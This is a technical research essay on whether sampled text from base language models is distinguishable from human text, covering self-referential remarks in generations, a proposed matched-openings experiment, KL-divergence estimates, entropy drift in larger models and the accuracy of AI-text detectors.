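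In *impressions from base gpt 4*, janus describes generating four continuations of 100 tokens at a time. Suppose one continuation in 100 contains a remark about being generated. A text made of 20 continuations, with no one choosing among alternatives, would have an 18% chance of containing at least one such remark. A user who reads four continuations at each of the 20 steps sees 80, and has a 55% chance of finding at least one with such a remark. If the user picks it because it is the most interesting, the rest of the text continues from it.

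janus acknowledges this problem. With Loom, the text tends to start describing itself and Loom, and it did so faster with the GPT-4 base model than with earlier ones. But janus also selects for text that is interesting and consistent, and this often favours passages that lead to such remarks. In a first long session where janus tried to keep the text on another subject, the model didn't address the reader as itself, though it made indirect allusions.

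The same notes contain evidence for and against the idea that mistakes trigger the remarks. After generating something slightly incoherent, the GPT-4 base model often produced a passage scolding the user for letting it generate gibberish, then ended the text. This fits janus's account of the Victorian phone. But janus also says that text becomes self-referential faster when it is coherent, which doesn't follow from that account. OpenAI hadn't given permission to publish the outputs, so nobody else can check either observation.

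The most striking published examples were selected even more heavily. Alexander quotes a Harry Potter story in which a professor describes spirits who exist only on the pages of a book, and he calls the story a "rigged demo". janus had explored many branches and chosen a favourite, and Alexander then quoted the best parts. In the essay *language ex machina*, code-davinci-002 turns to text that talks about itself. The only prompt was the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code", but the essay's curator deliberately steered it towards certain ideas. These examples show that a model can write such passages, but not how often it would do so without selection or steering.

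### The article by "an AI writer"

Hubinger and colleagues give an example that involved no selection among branches. They had text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, write a short article called "The future of AI". At the end, they supplied the words "This article was written by", and the model added "an AI writer". When they supplied the same words at the start instead, the model named "Sophia". (This looks like a person's name, but Sophia is also a well-known robot.)

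They suggest that the model may have become more confident that the author was a machine because the article read like machine text. Another possible explanation is that a sentence about authorship at the end of an article may occur mainly when the author is an AI. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the sentence's position and the amount of generated text before it together.

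OpenAI had trained this model to follow instructions, which Hubinger and colleagues warn may have biased it towards saying that it was an AI. They got the same output again on the same day but not when they tried later, apparently because OpenAI had changed the model.

They also infer that the model put most of its probability on an AI author. That doesn't follow from the output, because they used greedy decoding, which shows only the most likely token at each step. If the model gave 5% to "an AI writer" and split the other 95% among thousands of human names, none above 2%, the output could be the same.

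A better test would put the same words at the end of a human-written article on the same subject and compare the probabilities the model assigns to a machine author. If the probability were just as high there, the model would be responding to the subject or the position of the sentence.

### Convention or trace

All these remarks could be a convention learned from fiction and from writing about AI, or they could be responses to a trace of sampling in the context.

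#### How common the convention is

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) counts phrases used by or about chatbots in the text used to train two families of models. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a corpus assembled before chatbot transcripts were widespread. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer corpus, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example conversations used to post-train the model OLMo 2. Phrases that report a chatbot's speech, such as "the chatbot said", occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma, which is about seven times as large. The text used to train base models therefore includes some machines that talk, mostly as characters in somebody else's writing.

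The models' outputs fit these counts. Šekrst had a small OLMo 2 base model continue prompts about inner life, phrased in five ways. It wrote as an AI in the first person 765 times over the course of training, and 74% of these came from prompts that began a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was a plain question, the rate was only 0.8%. Post-training didn't produce a stable self-description either. The finished chat model usually denied being conscious in the standard words of an AI assistant, but when asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts.

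This is good evidence that genre strongly affects what a model writes about its author. It doesn't rule out an effect of sampling traces, because Šekrst wrote all the prompts and never compared sampled openings with corpus openings. The models also had at most 1.4 billion parameters, whereas janus's claim is about larger ones.

#### When a mistake triggers the convention

The two explanations can both be true. GPT-3's training text included discussions of GPT-2, which often quoted its repetition loops. Alexander reports that GPT-3 would sometimes get stuck in a loop and then write that the text was an example of a language model's output. In one case it repeated the word "and" on line after line, then wrote "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2". The loop made the remark likely, and the corpus supplied the words. It also supplied the wrong name, since the model was GPT-3. (The text was supposed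 to be documentation for Loom, so its subject made a mention of language models likely anyway.)

A model that checks text better than it writes it will also encounter mistakes in its own output. If such mistakes usually occur in quoted machine text, the model becomes more likely to write a remark about machines.

A made-up example shows how much evidence such a remark provides. Suppose phones appear in one in 10,000 Victorian stories in the corpus, and a fifth of those stories later explain the phone as part of a simulation. Of the stories without phones, one in 1,000 mentions a simulation for some other reason. Suppose also that a model mistakenly puts a phone in one Victorian story in 100 but otherwise predicts perfectly.

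Simulations then come up in about three in 1,000 of the model's stories and one in 1,000 of the corpus stories. If a reader learns only that a story mentions a simulation, the likelihood ratio is about 3 in favour of "sampled". Seeing the phone raises the ratio to 100, and the characters' discussion of the phone adds no further evidence, because that discussion is equally likely to follow a phone in either kind of story.

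The characters in this example have noticed the phone, not that they are generated. They would say the same thing if a person had written the phone into the story. Their conclusion happens to be true because a machine made the mistake this time.

### An experiment with matched openings

Even with an exact predictor, characters would say they are generated as often as characters in its corpus do. Such remarks would be evidence of detection if they were more common after sampled openings than after similar openings from the corpus.

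Šekrst proposes testing whether a report is evidence of the state it describes by considering whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same. A base model's report about the origin of its text always fails this test, because the same tokens produce the same activations whatever their origin. An experiment therefore has to compare many sampled openings with many real ones, to see whether characters' remarks about being generated are more common after the sampled ones.

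#### The comparison

The experiment needs a base model and several thousand documents from the same sources as the model's training text but not included in it. The researchers make two openings from each document. Both start with the document's first 50 tokens, then one continues with its next 500 tokens and the other with 500 tokens sampled from the model. The model then adds 500 more tokens to each opening, and the researchers count only the remarks about being generated that appear in these added tokens.

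Each pair has the same beginning, so the two sets start on the same topics, but sampled text may still shift towards AI or science fiction. Researchers can discard openings that already mention these subjects if they apply the same rule to both sets. The expected difference between the sets is still zero for an exact predictor.

A program should choose every continuation at random and keep all of them, so that users can't select which ones survive. It should sample without truncation or low temperature, because both leave traces of their own. Repeating the experiment with those settings would show whether they make characters say more often that they are generated.

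Scoring takes some care because a character can talk about a simulation without claiming that its own world is one. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task, has a coding scheme that could be adapted. It separates statements that the whole situation is a constructed simulation from uses of the same words inside the agent's world, such as "the scenario" for a Monday morning at work. A hedged suspicion counts if the agent takes it seriously. Scorers shouldn't know which kind of opening preceded each text.

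An excess could still come from mistakes like the Victorian phone. To test this, editors could insert similar mistakes into a third set of openings, taken from the corpus. If the remarks became as common after these openings as after sampled ones, the model would be responding to inconsistency, whoever caused it. If they were still more common after sampled openings, the model would be using something else that distinguishes its samples from human text.

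#### How large it would have to be

If remarks follow one corpus opening in 1,000 and two sampled openings in 1,000, the experiment needs about 23,500 openings of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A version that needs less compute adds "This text was written by" to every opening and measures the predicted probability of a machine author, as in the improved test of the "AI writer" example. This gives a measurement for every opening, so the experiment doesn't depend on counting rare remarks. However, it prompts for an answer, so it doesn't test the spontaneous remarks that janus reported.

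Nobody seems to have published either version. A 2019 study by He and colleagues compared continuations of real and sampled openings, but it measured quality and consistency. Researchers testing self-recognition usually ask the model about a finished text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* warns that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from invention.

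Šekrst's results suggest the remarks may be very rare in some models. Pythia-410M, which was trained on the Pile, produced 42,500 continuations of 50 prompts at various stages of training. Only 62 contained a first-person statement about being an AI, and Šekrst read them and judged them all accidental. With no genuine cases in 42,500 continuations, the true rate for those prompts is probably below one in 14,000. An experiment on such a model could miss even a large relative increase, so it would be better to start with a larger base model trained on a more recent corpus.

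## Whether the trace fades as models improve

Better models have a lower log loss, so their distributions are closer to the source's, and a reader should need more text to recognise their samples. If the loss kept falling, plain samples might eventually become indistinguishable from corpus text. But for prose, the best measurements so far suggest that at least one trace fades very slowly. The argument also applies only to base models with plain sampling, and most people use neither.

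### How much text a reader needs

Suppose a model's plain samples carry d nats of evidence per token on average, where d is KL(Q‖P). For the average evidence to reach 100 to 1 in favour of "sampled", a text needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{d} \text{ tokens}$$

That is about 460 tokens if d is 0.01, and 4,600 if d is 0.001. These figures are for a reader who knows both distributions, and a real reader will usually need more tokens.

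Individual texts also vary, so at a d of 0.01, about one 460-token sample in 16 would still look more like corpus text than model output if the model's errors are small and spread evenly over the text. The reader would need roughly 1,900 tokens to reduce that to one in 1,000.

Models can also write and read much longer texts than they used to. In 2023, a commenter on Greenblatt's post took 4,000 tokens as the typical context length. Some current models accept a million. The average evidence in a full context stays below 100 to 1 only if d is below about 0.001 for a 4,000-token context, or about 0.000005 for a million-token context. So d would have to fall 250-fold to offset the growth in context length.

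### How far the loss has fallen

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the log loss of the company's base models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the log loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

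The entropy of a fixed test set doesn't change, so any fall in the loss is an equal fall in KL(P‖Q). The older model's divergence must therefore have been at least as large as the fall, even though nobody knows the entropy. If a later model reached a loss of 0.76, GPT-3.5 must have been at least 0.23 nats per token away from the source, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms. On average, 20 tokens of real code would have been enough for a reader who knew both distributions to favour the corpus over GPT-3.5 by 100 to 1.

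The newest model, with a loss of 0.76, has no such minimum yet because there is no better model to compare it with. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know the entropy of its test data. The model is almost exact on this code if the entropy is 0.75, but still far from exact if it is 0.5. OpenAI expects to reach a loss of around 0.7. If it does, the current model must have had a divergence of at least 0.06, and 77 tokens would have been enough.

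The loss has fallen very unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz) points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but mostly through post-training and longer reasoning, which don't bring a base model's distribution any closer to its source.

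OpenAI's GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The test set is also small and contains only code, which matters because code and prose behave differently as models grow.

### Early estimates of the distance

Before companies published such figures, researchers tried to measure the distance between models and their sources more directly. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection would become harder as models improved. They proved a limit on any detector's AUROC:

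$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a total variation distance of 0.2, no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55.

The limit holds for any two distributions, so the argument depends on whether the distance shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first built a random source in which each token depends only on the one before it, and trained small recurrent networks on 20,000 three-token sequences from it. The sequences were short enough that they could calculate the distance exactly, and it fell as the networks got larger.

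They then compared text from the four sizes of GPT-2 with WebText, GPT-2's training set of web pages. There are too many possible texts to count how often each occurs, so they divided the vocabulary into five groups of roughly equal size and replaced every token with the label of its group. The distance between GPT-2's label sequences and WebText's fell as model size increased, at every sequence length they tried.

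Replacing tokens with labels can hide differences but can't create them, so the true distance is at least as large as the distance between the labels. It may be much larger, since a model could use each group of words at the right rate and still choose the wrong words within it. The experiment therefore shows that larger versions of GPT-2 corrected some errors, but not that their text as a whole was harder to detect.

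In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) measured the distance using a more realistic source. They derived a huge probabilistic grammar from a large collection of real text and used it to generate an artificial language. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest loss any model could achieve and see how close each network came. Some network designs came much closer than others, so a model's remaining error depends on its design as well as on how unpredictable the language is.

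Both studies leave open what happens over long texts. A larger model may have a smaller distance from the source at 100 tokens and still be easy to recognise at 10,000. Schnell points out that extra text can't make the best detector worse, but may not bring its error rate to zero. In the earlier example of worked sums, a model got too many first lines wrong and then predicted everything else exactly. Its distance from the source stays at 0.029 however many lines a reader sees. A real model probably keeps making errors, so the evidence should keep growing as the text gets longer.

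### Drift in small and large models

Cao and colleagues have done the most thorough study of whether *entropy miscalibration* shrinks as models get larger. Entropy miscalibration is the gap between a model's average entropy on its own text and its log loss on corpus text. Braverman and colleagues had earlier found such a gap in four older models.

The researchers tested 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story from a writing forum or a solution to a programming problem, and the model continued it by plain sampling for up to 1,024 tokens. There were 5,000 examples of each kind of text.

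The loss per token on the human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, but entropy rose over the course of the models' own text. It rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for articles and stories, but more slowly in the larger models for code.

To summarise the trend, the researchers fitted a power law for each model family and type of text, in which the gap is proportional to model size raised to an exponent. The gap shrinks as models grow if the exponent is negative, and stays the same if it is zero.

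| Text | Exponent in Pythia and Llama 2 | Exponent in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | about 0 | about −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Stories | about 0 | about −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Code | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | −0.33 |

A model ten times larger has a gap only 26% smaller if the exponent is −0.13, and 55% smaller if it is −0.35. Cao and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of −0.10, developers would need ten billion times more data to reduce the gap tenfold. With the exponent for code in the newer families, about 700 times more data would be enough.

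#### Why rare tokens could cause this

The predictions in the last column come from a simple model of how generated text goes wrong. The model learns by counting m tokens, drawn independently from a source in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. It then generates text by drawing tokens at the frequencies it counted. If it draws a token that appeared only once in training, it hasn't learned what should follow, and everything after that comes from a distribution with higher entropy.

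The probability of drawing such a token at any step is the number of tokens that occurred exactly once, divided by m. For large m, this is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

If α is 1.5, the exponent is −0.33. If α is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero, because new rare tokens keep appearing in the extra data almost as fast as the old ones become familiar.

If the simple model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a rare token at each step, 9.5% of its 1,000-token texts will contain at least one. With ten times as much training data, that share falls to 4.5% if α is 1.5, but only to 7.8% if α is 1.1.

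As long as such failures remain uncommon, the average entropy rises linearly with the length of the text. The total excess therefore grows with the square of the length, as in the worst case from imitation learning.

Cao and colleagues estimated α from how often the most common tokens occur in each type of text, and got 0.92 for the Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for code. The higher value for code matches the clearest pattern in the measurements, that the gap shrinks faster for code than for prose.

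The match is weaker in detail. For Wikipedia, the formula predicts that larger models should be slightly worse, but the newer families got somewhat better. The formula doesn't strictly apply there, because it assumes an unlimited vocabulary, and the probabilities of infinitely many tokens can add up to 1 only if α is above 1. It also doesn't explain why newer families improve faster than older ones on the same text. The researchers suspect that developers now finish training on better and less varied data, but most of the details aren't public. They also say that three kinds of text are too few to establish the relationship.

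Real models do better with rare words than the simple model does, because they can use the context. The researchers answer that ideas may follow the same pattern as words. However much text a model is trained on, some subjects will appear in it only once, and the model may make mistakes if it happens to start writing about one of them.

#### What the gap says about detection

The slow decline in the gap between entropy and loss means that this particular trace was still there in the largest models. It doesn't prove that the evidence per token declines equally slowly, because the gap doesn't measure how easily a reader could tell samples from corpus text. The two-token model with a probability of 0.5 had no gap and was still easy to detect.

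Because entropy rises, one simple test for plain samples from a base model could be to check whether the text's surprisal increases from beginning to end. The test would not always work, because individual samples vary a great deal. Cao and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations by entropy. The highest-entropy texts were incoherent, and those in the middle were good. The lowest-entropy texts were repetitive or were exact copies of training data, including a long list of tropical storms in alphabetical order.

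### Closing the gap

#### Lower temperature and instruction tuning

Cao and colleagues looked at why large models can produce long, coherent texts despite the drift. They lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8 in steps, and separately tested versions of the models that their developers had trained to follow instructions. Both changes reduced entropy and raised the log loss on human text.

The temperature that closed the gap was about the same for small and large models, which may be why people still use similar truncation settings on much better models. Instruction tuning reduced entropy most in the largest Qwen2.5 models, which ended up with entropy below their log loss, but other families didn't clearly follow this pattern.

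Some temperature below 1 therefore makes a model's entropy equal to its log loss, but the text still doesn't match the source. Lowering the temperature to that point raises the loss, and so raises KL(P‖Q). A reader who checked only whether entropy equals log loss would find nothing wrong, but one who knew both distributions could recognise corpus text as not the model's more easily than before.

#### A correction that costs nothing in theory

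Cao and colleagues also prove that a model could close the gap without raising its loss. For each possible next token, their method estimates the total entropy of everything the model would write after choosing it. It then makes tokens that lead to high entropy less likely:

$$q_{\text{new}}(x) \propto q(x)^{1+a}\, e^{-a F(x)}$$

Here F(x) is the estimated future entropy after token x, and a controls the strength of the correction. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but F is 100 nats for the first and 110 for the second. With a = 0.05, the first token's probability rises to 0.62 and the second's falls to 0.38.

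The method works backwards from the last position in the text. At each position, it chooses the value of a that gives the lowest loss on corpus text. Since setting a to zero leaves the model unchanged, the loss can't increase. The proof shows that these choices also bring the model's entropy close to its loss if the estimates of future entropy are accurate.

This correction looks further ahead than the one by Braverman and colleagues, which looked only one token ahead. It isn't practical, because it needs a separate estimator for each position and each token in the vocabulary. For texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that would be about 51 million estimators. But if such estimators are possible, a low loss doesn't have to come with rising entropy. If developers found an approximation that needed little compute, this trace could disappear much faster than the exponents imply,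 although other differences between Q and P might remain.

### Better models are also better readers

All of these estimates concern the writer. The reader may also be a language model, and may improve at the same time. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models one document at a time, without tools or examples for comparison, and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. The documents included human writing that an AI had edited, sometimes only lightly.

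In 2024, GPT-4o was 55% accurate at judging whether a person or an AI had written the prose, where guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026. The models also judged whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas. Accuracy correlated at 0.94 with a general index of model capability.

The most serious errors are false accusations, which have become very rare. On a larger set of documents, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only one of 9,687 human-written texts while detecting 97% of the texts written entirely by AI.

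These rates give a rough minimum for how different the two kinds of text are. A flag from Gemini is more than 9,000 times as likely for an AI text as for a human one. Counting the AI texts it misses, Gemini's verdict on an AI text provides almost 9 nats of evidence on average. The documents averaged 751 words, or perhaps 1,000 tokens, so KL(Q‖P) must be at least about 0.009 nats per token for this mixture of AI writers and human texts. This estimate is uncertain because there was only one false alarm, but even a false-alarm rate six times higher would lower the minimum only to about 0.007. The true divergence could be much larger, because no detector uses all the evidence in a text.

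The readers seem to rely largely on the habits of particular AI systems. In their explanations, for example, they cite hedged claims as a sign of AI prose and openly stated morals as a sign of AI ideas. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from 24 models released in 2026. We would expect this if readers learn these habits from machine text in their training data, which would include little text by new models.

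### Base and post-trained models in 2026

The AI texts in such tests come mainly from post-trained models, the kind most people encounter. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, both caught all 200 texts from recent leading models of this kind, including news articles and Reddit posts, and flagged none of 200 human texts. With samples of this size, the true error rates could still be as high as about 1.5%.

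The same two detectors give very different results for base models. Xu and colleagues had both versions of Llama-3-8B continue the first sentences of 256 human-written passages, and averaged the probability each detector gave that the author was human.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Post-trained | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The base model may still have left a trace. Cao and colleagues saw the entropy of this model, Llama-3-8B, climb as it generated text. The detectors may miss its text because they were trained mainly on text from assistants. The detector described earlier, which was trained on labelled samples from one base model, recognised 97% of that model's text. Xu and colleagues also used top-p sampling at 0.95, so they didn't test plain sampling, and longer texts might have been easier to detect.

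Detectors that rely only on surprisal and entropy have the opposite weakness. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that, in tests with the post-trained model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the detectors did much worse when the model wrote in response to instructions than when it continued the beginning of a human text. One likely reason is that the detector has only the answer and not the instructions, so a word that was almost certain given the user's request may be scored as surprising.

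Current text may therefore be easy or hard to detect, depending on which models and readers we compare. A falling log loss won't necessarily make an assistant's text harder to recognise, because post-training deliberately moves the model away from the source. Kaplan notes that the base model's loss doesn't depend on this later stage. Truncated sampling would leave a trace even if the base model matched the source exactly.

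### Greenblatt's 2023 forecast

In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, Greenblatt predicted that even in the harder case of plain samples, language models would often write text that was easy to distinguish from the real thing "until the singularity", at least in samples longer than a few thousand tokens. Greenblatt wasn't confident about this. The post's main practical evidence was that models often got stuck in loops, and Greenblatt wasn't sure how to interpret that.

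The forecast has held up for the models that outsiders can test. Cao and colleagues found that base models with up to 72 billion parameters drifted noticeably within about 1,000 tokens, and that size made little difference for prose. But the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. Nobody seems to have published long plain samples from the base models behind the newest systems.

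OpenAI's figures suggest that those models are probably not close enough to the source to refute Greenblatt. The divergence must be less than about 0.0015 nats per token to keep the evidence in 3,000 tokens below 100 to 1. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss falls by that much in four days, so its current models must have a larger divergence unless progress on its test data is about to stop. The comparison is imperfect because the figures are for code and measure KL(P‖Q) after openings from real text, whereas the evidence in a sample depends on KL(Q‖P) after openings the model wrote.

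Greenblatt predicted that samples would be easy to distinguish from real text, but a large divergence only makes them distinguishable in principle. Commercial detectors already classify short passages from a fairly weak base model as human, so samples could stop being easy to distinguish long before any model is close to perfect. A company with a current base model could test the prediction by training a classifier on plain samples of several thousand tokens and real documents of the same length, then checking how well it classifies the ones held out from training.
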